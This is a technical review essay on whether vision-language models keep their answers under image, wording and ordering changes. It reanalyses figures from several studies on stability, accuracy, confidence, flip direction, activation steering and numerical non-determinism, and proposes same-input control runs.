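Under image changes, the model's answers are stable on 71% of examples, and 88% of those answers are right, so 62.5% of all examples are both stable and right. Overall accuracy is 78.7%, so the remaining 16.2 points come from the 29% of examples that are unstable, where accuracy is 56%. The model is wrong on 12% of the stable examples, which is 8.5% of all examples. It gets 21.3% of all examples wrong, so 40% of its errors are stable under image changes.

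NaturalBench questions have two possible answers, so 56% accuracy is only a little better than guessing. The 56% is approximate, because another table in Rosenfeld et al. implies that 64% of examples are visually stable, not 71%. If 64% is correct, accuracy on unstable examples would be 62%, and 36% of errors would be stable.

Suppose a user has a person check every visually unstable answer. Based on the table's figures, the person would check 29% of the answers and catch 60% of the errors, but more than half of the answers they checked would be correct. About 12% of the unchecked answers would be wrong.

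The third column alone overstates the benefit of a stricter test. Requiring stability under all three kinds of change, instead of only visual changes, raises accuracy from 88% to 91% among the examples that pass, but also from 56% to 69% among those that fail. Of the examples that pass the visual test but fail the full one, 83% are correct, so the extra tests mostly reject correct answers. Failing the full test is therefore weaker evidence of an error than failing the visual test.

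In their introduction, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a negative correlation between stability and accuracy, but the correlation is positive. Accuracy falls as answer entropy rises, and high entropy means low stability.

### Why the link exists, and a second check

When a model's answer to a two-answer question changes between variants of an example, it is wrong on at least one of them, whereas a stable answer is either right on all of them or wrong on all of them. How well stability predicts correctness therefore depends on how often the model is consistently wrong. A model that always answers yes is stable on every example, so its stability doesn't help us identify correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stable answers are informative because it is consistently wrong much less often than it is consistently right.

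Counts from Wani and colleagues allow the same comparison for another model and benchmark. When they shifted SEED-Bench images, 17,232 variants came from images that Qwen3-VL-2B had originally answered correctly, and 10,712 from images it had answered wrongly. The answer became wrong on 694 variants in the first group (4.0%) and right on 618 in the second. The overall flip rate of 6.2% implies that about 420 more answers moved from one wrong option to another, so nearly 10% of wrong answers changed, more than twice the rate for right answers. This estimate is slightly rough because the flip rate is an average over four subsets of images and the counts cover one.

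### Whether stability adds anything to confidence

A model that is unsure of its answer is more likely to be wrong, and it may also be more likely to flip. If so, its confidence on the original input could provide the same warning from one run instead of 28. Rosenfeld and colleagues report these correlations for Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| | Visual stability | Stability under rewording | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
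| Visual stability | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Stability under rewording | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

Stability under image changes correlates strongly with the model's confidence, while stability under rewording correlates with it only weakly. Rewording is therefore the more promising source of information that confidence doesn't already provide, although by itself it is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

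The 0.76 correlation is hard to interpret because Rosenfeld and colleagues never define confidence. It could be the probability of the chosen answer on the original image, or an average over the variants. An average would be high partly because the variants agree, so some of the correlation would result from how confidence was calculated.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then asked whether visual and textual instability are linked only because both rise when the model is unsure. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables X and Y, it is

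I(X, Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

It is zero when the two are independent. The conditional version, I(X, Y | C), computes the same quantity among examples with similar confidence C and averages the results. Rosenfeld and colleagues sorted visual entropy, language entropy and confidence into ten bins each and found

I(visual, language | confidence) / I(visual, language) = 0.276

They conclude that confidence explains most of the link and that roughly a quarter of it is direct.

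Binning can produce a remainder like this even when no direct link exists, because examples in the same confidence bin still differ in confidence, and those differences can change both entropies together. If a bin runs from 0.9 to 1.0 and holds most of the examples, conditioning on the bin removes little of confidence's influence.

A second problem with small counts is that mutual information estimated from a finite sample is too high on average. For two variables with ten bins each, the excess is about 81/(2N) nats, where N is the number of examples. Conditioning on ten confidence bins splits the data into ten smaller tables and makes the excess about ten times larger. With all 7,600 NaturalBench examples and every cell in use, the excess is 0.005 nats without conditioning and 0.053 with it. Two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.26 have only 0.035 nats of mutual information.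 The actual excess should be smaller, because most examples have zero entropy and many cells are therefore probably empty. It could still account for a good part of the 0.276.

Rosenfeld and colleagues say that the ratio barely depends on the number of bins. This is only partly reassuring, because finer bins reduce the first problem and worsen the second, so the two effects can cancel. Shuffling language entropy among examples in the same confidence bin and recomputing the ratio would measure the second problem directly, because whatever remained would be an artefact.

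The correlations in the table suggest a smaller remainder. The correlation between the two kinds of stability falls from 0.26 to about 0.08 when confidence is held fixed. If the variables were normally distributed, only 8% of the mutual information would remain. The entropies are mostly zero, which is far from normal, so this doesn't refute the 0.276, but it is a reason not to treat "a quarter" as established.

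The ratio describes how visual instability relates to textual instability. Even an exact ratio wouldn't show what a user wants to know, which is whether stable answers are right more often than unstable ones at the same confidence. Comparing the accuracy of stable and unstable answers within each confidence bin would settle that, but Rosenfeld and colleagues don't report this comparison.

A user who can't see a model's token probabilities can still prompt it for a confidence score. Paruchuri and colleagues did this with seven models on the medical benchmark MedXpertQA, requesting a score from 0 to 1 after each of three passages of evidence. They compared each model's doubt (one minus its final score) with its any-flip rate, which is how often its answer changed under reordering. The any-flip rate was higher for every model, by 8.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and by 62.1 for ChatGPT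 5.4-mini.

Some of this gap would appear even if the model's stated confidence were perfectly accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer under 90% of orderings and the same wrong answer under the rest, and states a confidence of 0.9. Over six independent orderings, its answer would change at least once 47% of the time, so the method would record a gap of 37 points. A 62-point gap is too large to dismiss this way, but an 8.8-point gap doesn't show overconfidence.

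### Predicting one model's errors from other models' stability

Rosenfeld and colleagues claim that the stability of small open models' answers predicts when a larger closed model will be right. For each NaturalBench example, they recorded whether the open models' answers stayed the same under each type of perturbation. They then trained a linear classifier on 75% of the data to predict from these records whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer correctly, and tested it on the other 25%.

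The classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers with a precision of 92%, meaning that 92% of the answers it marked as correct were correct. At the same precision, a threshold on Gemini's own confidence identified only 21%. When Rosenfeld and colleagues lowered that threshold enough to identify 40%, precision dropped to 87%.

Gemini answers 82% of NaturalBench examples correctly, so marking every answer as correct would give a precision of 82%. The classifier marks about 36% of the answers as correct, and 8% of those are wrong, compared with 18% of all answers. This is useful for deciding which answers to accept without checking, but the classifier misses 60% of the correct answers.

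The strength of this result depends on the size of the test set, which Rosenfeld and colleagues don't state. They ran Gemini's perturbation tests on the first 560 images. If they used the same 560 here, the test set had 140 examples. The classifier would then have marked about 50 answers as correct, 4 of them wrongly, compared with about 7 errors in 53 answers for Gemini's confidence at the same recall. A 95% interval for the classifier's 92% precision would run from about 81% to 97%, which includes both the 87% precision of Gemini's confidence and the starting accuracy of 82%. If they used all 7,600 examples, the classifier would have made about 54 errors against 93 for Gemini's confidence, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance.

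They also don't mention whether they kept the two images for each NaturalBench question in the same split. A random split can put one in the training data and the other in the test data. The classifier sees only stability records, not the questions, so it has little chance to memorise answers. But paired examples may be hard for the same reasons, and 140 test examples would then carry less information than 140 independent ones. Splitting the data by question would avoid this.

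The method works even though the models' unstable examples overlap only weakly. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured how closely the visually stable examples of each pair of open models matched, using the Matthews correlation, which is 1 if two models have the same stable examples and 0 if their stable examples are unrelated. The correlation ranges from 0.11, between LLaVA-1.5 and each of the two Qwen models, to 0.35, between the two Qwen models. The classifier probably benefits from combining several models.

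Those records may mostly reflect how hard the question is. A simpler test is whether the small models give the same answer as Gemini on the original image, which needs one run per model and no perturbations. Rosenfeld and colleagues compare their classifier only with Gemini's confidence, so it is unclear how much of its success comes from measuring stability.

### Do more accurate models flip less?

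A relationship that holds between the examples of one model need not hold between models. Wani and colleagues find that larger models are more accurate but no more stable, and usually less so:

| Model | Accuracy, SEED-Bench | Any-flip rate, SEED-Bench | Any-flip rate, MMMU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% | 24.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 44.3% |
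| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% | 61.2% |

The least accurate model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, is also the most stable. Across these seven models, the Spearman rank correlation between SEED-Bench accuracy and the any-flip rate is 0.25, so more accurate models flip slightly more, if anything. Adding Qwen3-VL-32B, whose measured accuracy seems to result from a scoring fault, lowers the correlation to 0.05.

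Paruchuri and colleagues report nearly the opposite. Across 18 models, more capable models were almost always more stable under reordering, with a rank correlation of about -0.95 between capability and the mean any-flip rate.

LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B shows why a weak model can look stable. Its accuracy is only 33%, and guessing among four options would give 25%. If it chooses mainly from the option texts, changing the image has little effect on its choice. Wani and colleagues scored the options, so the model could not decline to answer. They do not report its accuracy without the image, which would confirm that it relies on the option texts if it stayed near 33%.

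Saxena and colleagues ran that control on other models and call the difference in accuracy with and without the image "visual gain". For Qwen3-VL-4B, removing the image lowers accuracy by 48.2 percentage points on MMBench but only 7.1 on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions. A stability test on MMMU-Pro would therefore be much weaker evidence of how well that model handles changed images than one on MMBench. Reporting visual gain alongside visual stability would distinguish models that extract the same information from every variant from models that barely use the image.

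High accuracy forces a low flip rate. If a model is right on 98% of its runs over six orderings, at most 12% of the examples can contain a wrong answer, so its any-flip rate can't exceed 12%. Paruchuri and colleagues estimate capability and count flips from the same runs, which strengthens this built-in connection. They treat the correlation as a description of their 18 models, not as a general law, partly because models from one family are not independent.

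Facet-Probe also tested a wider range of models, from one with 0.8 billion parameters to the leading closed models of May 2026, while Wani and colleagues tested only open models. A trend can appear across the wider range even if there is none within part of it.

It also matters what the researchers changed. The -0.95 uses an average over five kinds of reordering, and the effect of model size differs between them. These are any-flip rates in percent, from the smallest model in each family to the largest:

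| Family | Model sizes | Reordered options | Reordered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-VL | 0.8B, 2B, 4B, 9B, 27B | 79, 67, 46, 40, 27 | 35, 58, 33, 20, 26 |
| InternVL3.5 | 4B, 8B, 14B, 38B | 45, 44, 40, 29 | 23, 33, 26, 25 |
| MedGemma | 4B, 27B | 57, 43 | 19, 19 |

Larger models are consistently more stable when the options are reordered. The pattern is irregular for image reordering, which looks more like the results of Wani and colleagues. Kimi-VL, an open model, changes its answer on 18% of examples when the images are reordered, compared with 31% for the closed ChatGPT 5.4-mini. The margins of error on the image figures are wide, so size could still have a modest benefit.

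Text overlays could make the more capable models in Wani and colleagues' results look less stable. Such a model may be better at reading "Answer is B" on a picture and more likely to follow it, and the any-flip rate counts this as instability. Overlays can't explain the whole pattern, because the share of images affected also rises from Gemma-3-4B to Gemma-3-12B for shifts (22.9% to 35.5%) and rotation (23.4% to 34.1%). This comparison depends on the scoring of the 4B model, whose reported accuracy doesn't match its counts.

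The way models answer may matter most. In Facet-Probe, models write out a reply and can reason first, whereas Wani and colleagues read the option probabilities immediately after the prompt. Jung and colleagues offer a useful comparison, because they changed images, as Wani and colleagues did, but let the models write their answers:

| Model | Accuracy on original images | Any-flip rate under exposure changes |
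| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

Here, answer flips become steadily rarer as accuracy rises, so changing the image does not by itself remove the relationship between stability and accuracy. With four models from four families, it isn't possible to separate the effect of written answers from the effect of a wider range of ability. Running Wani and colleagues' variants on the same models with written answers would separate the two effects.

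The results suggest that much more capable models tend to be more stable, but they don't support assuming that the next size up in an open model family will be. They also show that stability can't be used to rank models when there are no reference answers, because a model that performs close to chance can be the most stable.

### Flips that correct a wrong answer

The number of flips overstates the loss in accuracy, because many flips correct a wrong answer. In Wani and colleagues' test of Qwen3-VL-2B, shifting the image caused roughly 1,730 flips. About 40% of them turned a right answer wrong, 36% turned a wrong answer right, and the rest changed one wrong answer to another. Shrinking the image and restoring its resolution corrected 106 answers and introduced 95 errors, while rotating it corrected 262 and introduced 390.

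When a shift changed one of the model's wrong answers, the new answer was right about 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice among the other three options. On these examples, the correct answer was often close to being chosen on the original image.

Saxena and colleagues separate the two directions for the image corruptions in VLM-RobustBench. Their harmful flip rate is the share of all examples that go from right to wrong, and their helpful flip rate is the share that go from wrong to right. Averaged over models, the results are:

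| Severity of the corruption | MMBench, harmful | MMBench, helpful | MMMU-Pro, harmful | MMMU-Pro, helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| Middle | 3.4% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
| High | 6.3% | 1.8% | 4.5% | 2.8% |

Mild corruptions mostly exchange one set of errors for another, while severe ones destroy information and cause a clear loss.

Both rates are fractions of all examples, so they don't account for how many answers were right or wrong to begin with. On MMBench, the models are right on about 88% of clean images, which leaves few wrong answers to correct. Low-severity corruptions spoil about 2% of the right answers and correct about 9% of the wrong ones. On MMMU-Pro, where accuracy averages 36%, they spoil 6% of the right answers and correct just under 3% of the wrong ones. MMMU-Pro has ten options per question, so a wrong answer can change to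 any of eight other wrong options.

For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, helpful flips even outnumbered harmful ones, about 2.8% versus 2.4%. Nearly three-quarters of the 133 corruption settings raised its accuracy above the clean score. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that the model hardly relies on the images in that benchmark, and its low visual gain supports that interpretation. But every setting is compared with the same clean run on 532 examples, and the average improvement is only about two answers. If the clean run scored slightly low by chance, most of the settings would look like improvements.

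### Restoring the original answer or choosing among several

Jung and colleagues developed a method called FlipDir that tries to make a model give its original answer when the image has changed slightly. It doesn't retrain the model or need the original image at the time of use. It works in three steps:

1. For a given model, dataset and type of image change, collect pairs of an original image and a variant that flips the answer. For each pair, subtract the model's internal activations on the original from those on the variant, at the last token of the prompt.
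2. Find the few directions that account for most of these differences, using singular value decomposition. Jung and colleagues keep eight directions, the columns of a matrix U.
3. While the model generates text on a new image, reduce the part of its activation vector h that lies along those directions: h′ = h − αUUᵀh, where α sets the strength.

The third step switches on when the model's two most probable next tokens are less than 0.3 apart in probability and off when they are more than 0.7 apart. It targets small gaps because flips tend to begin there. In stored outputs, 93% of the tokens at which a flipped response diverged had a gap below 0.3, compared with 12% of other tokens.

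Jung and colleagues score FlipDir by the share of flipped answers it returns to the original answer, the share of unflipped answers it preserves on changed images, and the share of answers it preserves on original images. The harmonic mean of these three rates was higher for FlipDir than for any competing method in all 18 settings, by 2.8 points on average. On M3CoT, a multi-step reasoning benchmark, FlipDir restored 64.5% of the answers that Qwen3-VL-8B flipped under exposure changes. It preserved 87.9% of the answers that had not flipped under those changes and 87.4% of the answers on the original images.

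All three rates use the model's original answer as the reference, so restoring a wrong answer counts as a success. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it by arguing that an accuracy score rewards lucky changes of answer. Their choice is fair for testing consistency, but it doesn't make the restored answers better. If a method could undo every flip caused by the shifts in Wani and colleagues' test, it would recover 694 right answers and bring back 618 errors, raising accuracy from 61.4% to 61.7%. For the severe corruptions in VLM-RobustBench, perfect restoration would gain about 4.5 points on MMBench, because the original images are better evidence than the corrupted ones.

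The harmonic mean also does not depend on how common flips are. In the exposure setting above, FlipDir fixes 64.5% of flips but changes 12.1% of the answers that had not flipped. It therefore reduces the total number of changed answers only if more than about 16% of variants flip without it. This break-even rate ranges from about 8% to 38% across the 18 settings. FlipDir would create more flips than it removed in all of them at the 7% flip rate that Rosenfeld and colleagues measured for small image changes. Jung and colleagues measured FlipDir's rates on groups of variants selected for each model, and the rates could differ in a random sample, so this calculation is a reason to test the method on ordinary variants before using it.

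A user who can run the model several times doesn't have to favour the original. Paruchuri and colleagues compared some alternatives on 26 combinations of model, benchmark and type of reordering, using two Gemini models. Average accuracy was 62.9% with one run, 64.8% with a majority vote over three orderings, and 64.0% with a vote over six. Answering only when two runs agreed also gave 64.8%, but left about a fifth of the examples unanswered.

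These gains are small because few of the errors depend on the order. Paruchuri and colleagues also calculated the accuracy with the best of the six orderings, which was 67.4%. If they chose the best ordering separately for each example, as seems likely, the model got 32.6% of the examples wrong in all six. These examples account for nearly 90% of the errors in a single run, and neither voting nor checking for disagreement can correct them.

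## What a single deterministic answer hides

A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and a model that gives it 0.99 produce the same answer under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, so any spread among the answers has to come from the perturbed variants of the input. But it also discards the probabilities, so the same answer entropy can come from tiny changes in probability or from complete reversals.

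### Uncertainty within a variant and differences between variants

Suppose we know the model's full distribution over the answers. Write p_v(a) for the probability of answer a on variant v, counting the original as one of the m variants, and p̄(a) for the average of these probabilities. Then

H(p̄) = (1/m) Σ H(p_v) + I(V; A)

The left side is the entropy we would find by picking a variant at random and sampling one answer. The first term on the right is the average entropy within a variant, which is the model's ordinary uncertainty about a fixed input. The second is the mutual information between the variant V and the answer A:

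I(V; A) = (1/m) Σ p_v(a) log [p_v(a) / p̄(a)], summed over variants and answers

The average KL divergence from each variant's answer distribution p_v to the mean distribution p̄ is zero when every variant has the same distribution. It equals H(p̄) minus the average entropy within variants. This follows from writing the logarithm in the divergence as log p_v(a) − log p̄(a). The first term averages to minus the entropy within variants, and the second, with its minus sign, averages to H(p̄).

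Greedy decoding replaces each p_v with a distribution that puts all its weight on the top answer and so has zero entropy. The answer entropy of Rosenfeld and colleagues is therefore pure mutual information, but between the variant and a rounded answer. The rounding can hide a change in the probabilities or exaggerate it. In each row below, half of the variants have one probability of "yes" and half have the other (entropies in nats):

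| Probability of "yes" | Greedy answer entropy | Entropy of the average | Average within variants | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.0002 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | 0 | 0.562 | 0.443 | 0.119 |

If a model gives "yes" a 55% probability under every perturbation of a yes/no example, greedy decoding always returns "yes" and the model looks perfectly certain, although sampling would give an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the probability alternates between 51% and 49%, the greedy answer flips each time and its entropy is the highest a yes/no question allows, although the distribution hardly changes. If the probability instead drops from 95% to 55% on half of the perturbations, the mutual information between the perturbation and the sampled answer is nearly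 600 times as high as in the 51%/49% case, but the greedy answer never changes.

The butterfly example, with its wide swings in probability, looks like the row with 0.95 and 0.05. But we can't tell from one image how many of the flips in a benchmark are large swings and how many are near-ties.

Separating the two terms requires the probabilities, which log-likelihood scoring provides for each option. Without them, a researcher can sample several answers per variant, but has to group free-form answers by meaning. Ten samples from each of 28 inputs take 280 runs, and for a yes/no question the estimated mutual information would still average about 0.05 nats even if the distribution never changed, so a researcher could not distinguish the 51/49 case from no change.

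Sampling repeatedly from an unchanged input measures the uncertainty within a variant. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked text models each multiple-choice question ten times and called a question consistent if at least nine answers agreed. They varied the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens; zero is equivalent to greedy decoding. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU-Redux, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent on 79% of questions at a temperature of 0.3 and on 50% at 1.0, while its average accuracy fell only from 64.5% to 61.6%. The larger Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 94% even at 1.0.

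At that temperature, 86% of the smaller model's consistent answers were correct. Repeated sampling therefore provides information about correctness that a single greedy answer lacks. But sampling can also confound perturbation studies, because at a temperature of 1.0 this model's answers to about half of the questions would look unstable even if the questions were unchanged.

### Margin

The margin measures how far an answer is from flipping. Wani and colleagues define it as the gap in log-probability between the chosen option o* and its strongest competitor:

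margin(x) = s(o* | x) − max s(o | x), with the maximum over all o other than o*

For a yes/no question, the margin is 0.04 nats when the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, 0.20 when they are 0.55 and 0.45, and 2.94 when they are 0.95 and 0.05. We can follow an answer across variants by keeping o* fixed at the original answer, which makes the margin negative after a flip. A fall from 2.94 to 0.20 leaves the answer unchanged, but a much smaller further change could flip it. Wani and colleagues call this latent instability.

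They also report margins for flips on POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image. On questions where Qwen3-VL-2B had wrongly reported an object in the original image, perturbations moved the margin towards "no", and it averaged about −0.96 for the answers that flipped. If the logarithms are natural, "no" was then about 2.6 times as probable as "yes". These flips all corrected one kind of error, so the figure may not hold for other flips, but it is some evidence that near-ties do not fully explain flips.

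Margins can also reveal a shift that almost never changes an answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave the text model Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing the gendered words from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 on average. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of 0.5 rarely moved them across zero. Swapping the gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a harmless paraphrase did.

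Yang and colleagues therefore prefer measures that compare the probabilities for each example. One of these, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, equals the mutual information above when there are two variants. In their simulations it reliably detected moderate shifts, while the flip rate detected them only slightly more often than it gave false alarms. Like the margin, the divergence requires token probabilities.

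### When the answer stays and the representation moves

Wani and colleagues also compared Qwen3-VL-2B's internal activations on the original image with those on each variant. They took vectors from the model's final layer and measured the cosine distance between them, which they call representation drift. To give this distance a scale, they divided it by the average distance between an image and other images picked at random. The table sets their results beside the flip rates for the same kinds of change:

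| Family | Drift, as a share of the distance between unrelated images | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift | 4.1% | 6.2% |
| Padding or cropping | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Scaling | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| Padded scaling | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Rotation | 8.8% | 12.2% |
| Overlay with an instruction | 77.7% | 19.2% |

Adding an overlay to an image moves the model's internal representation more than three-quarters as far as replacing the image with an unrelated one, yet about four in five overlays leave the answer unchanged. Wani and colleagues conclude that a stable answer can hide a large internal change.

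The 77.7% figure probably overstates the drift, because it comes from the position with the strongest effect, where the vector averages the tokens of a freely generated answer. A reworded reply can add to the drift there even if it means the same thing. The standard deviation is 88.6%, larger than the mean, so some overlays must have moved the representation extremely far while many moved it much less. The average may also include the variants that flipped, since no exclusion is described.

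Activations at the last prompt token are cleaner evidence because the model has not yet generated anything. The cosine distance there was 0.134 for overlays and 0.011 for shifts when the prompt left out the answer options, and 0.082 for overlays and 0.005 for shifts when it listed them. Overlays still moved the representation 12 to 16 times as far as shifts, so the wording of the reply can't explain the whole effect.

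It is much less clear whether this drift makes a later flip more likely. The perturbation families rank in the same order by drift and by flip rate, which suggests some connection. But overlays cause nearly nine times as much drift as rotation and only 1.6 times as many flips. Much of the overlays' drift may only reflect the presence of writing in the image. A model has to represent the words "Answer is B" even if it correctly ignores them when answering, and a change in its activations affects the answer only if it changes the options' relative scores.

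The margin captures that effect directly, so it is a better warning of a flip than drift. Drift would add information if, among examples with the same margin and an unchanged answer, those with more drift flipped more often under new variants. Wani and colleagues find that variants which flip the answer show larger changes in how much the model's internal representations of neighbouring image patches differ. This links an internal change to a flip on the same variant, but a user would need the change to predict flips on untried variants.

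### Greedy decoding does not always repeat itself

Even with greedy decoding, an unchanged input may not always get the same answer, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can't represent anything between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each addition rounds back down.

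A GPU, the type of processor that usually runs these models, adds many numbers in parallel. The order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. A different order slightly changes the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. If two tokens are nearly tied, the top one can change, and the model then continues from a different token.

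Yuan and colleagues measured this on four text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of which write out long reasoning. They ran mathematics and programming benchmarks with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated the tests in BF16, in FP16 (a more precise 16-bit format) and in the 32-bit format FP32. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points:

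| Model and benchmark | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), AIME'24 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning), MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME'24 | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |

AIME'24 is a small set of competition problems, so a few changed answers shift a model's accuracy a lot. Rounding differences are also more likely to change a token somewhere when the reasoning is long. In one case, the most likely token was "know" under one configuration (49.75%, with "have" at 43.91%) and "have" under another (46.65%, with "know" at 46.64%).

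Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, isolated the effect of batch size by running each text sequence through the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B twice on its own and once in a batch of 32. In FP16, batching changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions (0.19%), while repeating the unbatched run changed none. All 62 changes were among the 4.3% of positions where the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart.

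The difference between two logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, so this gap is the margin for a single token. The 51/49 case has a margin of 0.04, which is within the range where batching alone changed the top token. The 55/45 case, at 0.20, is outside that range, but BF16 widens it. In a separate BF16 test on mathematics questions, half of the changes in a fine-tuned version of the model happened at gaps of up to 0.125, and the largest gap at which a change happened was 0.5. A flip between two such near-ties may be reproducible on one machine and disappear on another.

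Higher precision made the top token much less sensitive to batching. In a comparison on one GPU, batching changed the top token at 320 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. Sequence length also mattered. In a BF16 test with 256 tokens, batching slightly changed the logit gap at more than half of all positions. With 512 tokens, it didn't change the gap at any position for any of the three batch sizes tested. A researcher who tested only the longer sequences could therefore wrongly conclude that batching has no effect.

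This matters for stability tests because the variants can change the sequence length. A reworded question usually has a different number of tokens, and in a model that accepts images of different sizes, a padded image can produce more image vectors. A flip could then come partly from a different order of addition, even if the batch size never changes.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested other parts of the software with greedy decoding. Rerunning Qwen3-8B with the same software changed the text of its replies to 0.86% of mathematics questions. Switching between two implementations of the same attention calculation, a central step in these models, changed 55% of replies. In a separate test, prefix caching, which reuses stored calculations for the beginning of a prompt, changed 51.5%. Prefix caching could easily affect a stability test that rewords a question about the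 same image. If the image comes first in the prompt, the software may process it for the first wording and reuse the result for the rest.

A reply's wording can change without changing its answer. When Verma repeated the caching test on five groups of 200 questions, 46.9% of Qwen3-8B's replies differed, but only 1.5% of answers went from correct to wrong, and the published averages imply that 1.4% went from wrong to correct. Numerical noise therefore changed the correctness of about 3% of answers, which is not small compared with the 6% to 8% flip rates that many image changes produce. The comparison is rough because Qwen3-8B wrote out solutions to text problems, while many visual questions need only one word.

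FP32 removes most of this noise but takes roughly twice the memory and computation, according to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty. Yuan and colleagues' version uses less memory by storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32. Users of closed models usually can't choose either, and some can't even request greedy decoding. Paruchuri and colleagues left out the temperature setting for the Claude and ChatGPT models in Facet-Probe because the interfaces to these reasoning models reject it.

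### Repeating the unchanged input

The remedy is a same-input control, which measures how often answers change when nothing in the input does. For a test with 27 variants, it works as follows:

1. Run the original once to get the reference answer.
2. Run it another 27 times, mixed in with the variants, using the same software, precision and batch settings.
3. Map all the outputs to answers with the same rule.
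4. Compute the flip rate of the repeats and the flip rate of the variants against the same reference answer.
5. Compare the two rates. For a benchmark, resample whole examples, each with its repeats and variants, to get an interval for the difference.

The numbers of repeats and variants must match if the comparison uses the any-flip rate.

For a single example, a permutation test is enough. Suppose the answer flips on five of 27 variants and on none of 27 repeats. If variants were no more likely to flip than repeats, all five flips would fall among the variants with probability

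C(27, 5) / C(54, 5) ≈ 0.026

With four flips, the probability is 0.055, which just misses a 5% threshold. Unstable NaturalBench examples averaged about five flips in Rosenfeld and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so many of them would not pass. Anyone screening thousands of examples would need a stricter threshold. If the system is known to be deterministic, as Jung and colleagues' was, a single flip is enough to show that the variant caused the change.

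When a model samples its answers, estimating the sampling noise by repeating only the original input can give the wrong result. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.55 on the original and 0.95 on a variant. Two runs of the original disagree 49.5% of the time, while a run of the original and a run of the variant disagree 45.5% of the time. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives −4 points, as if the variant had made the model more stable, although the probability of "yes" rose by 40 points.

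Repeating the variants as well solves this. Write d(p, r) for the probability that an answer drawn from p differs from one drawn from r. Then

d(p, r) − ½ [d(p, p) + d(r, r)] = ½ Σ (p(a) − r(a))²

The right side is zero only if the two distributions are the same. In the example, two runs of the variant disagree 9.5% of the time, so the average disagreement rate for repeated inputs is 29.5%, and the excess is 16 points. Running every variant twice is enough to estimate the excess across a benchmark, but it doubles the compute.

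Facet-Probe has a control of the simpler kind. Paruchuri and colleagues ran the original order six times and subtracted the resulting any-flip rate from the rate over six different orders:

Δ = any-flip rate (six orders) − any-flip rate (six repeats of one order)

They did this for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and Gemini-Flash 3 at temperature zero. The test covered 12 combinations of model, benchmark and type of reordering, of which they report eight as verified. Four of the eight, in percent, are:

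| What changed order | Model | Repeats of one order | Different orders | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images, MedFrameQA | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Images, MedFrameQA | Gemini-Flash 3 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| Evidence, MedXpertQA | Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Evidence, MedXpertQA | Gemini-Flash 3 | 15 | 21 | 6 |

For Gemini-Flash 3, six repeats of an unchanged input produced about 70% as many unstable examples as six different orders. When the order of the MMLU-Pro options changed, the excess over the repeats made up 51% to 75% of the any-flip rate. Paruchuri and colleagues excluded two more of the eight combinations from this comparison because they used Mantis-Eval, where most questions mention image positions.

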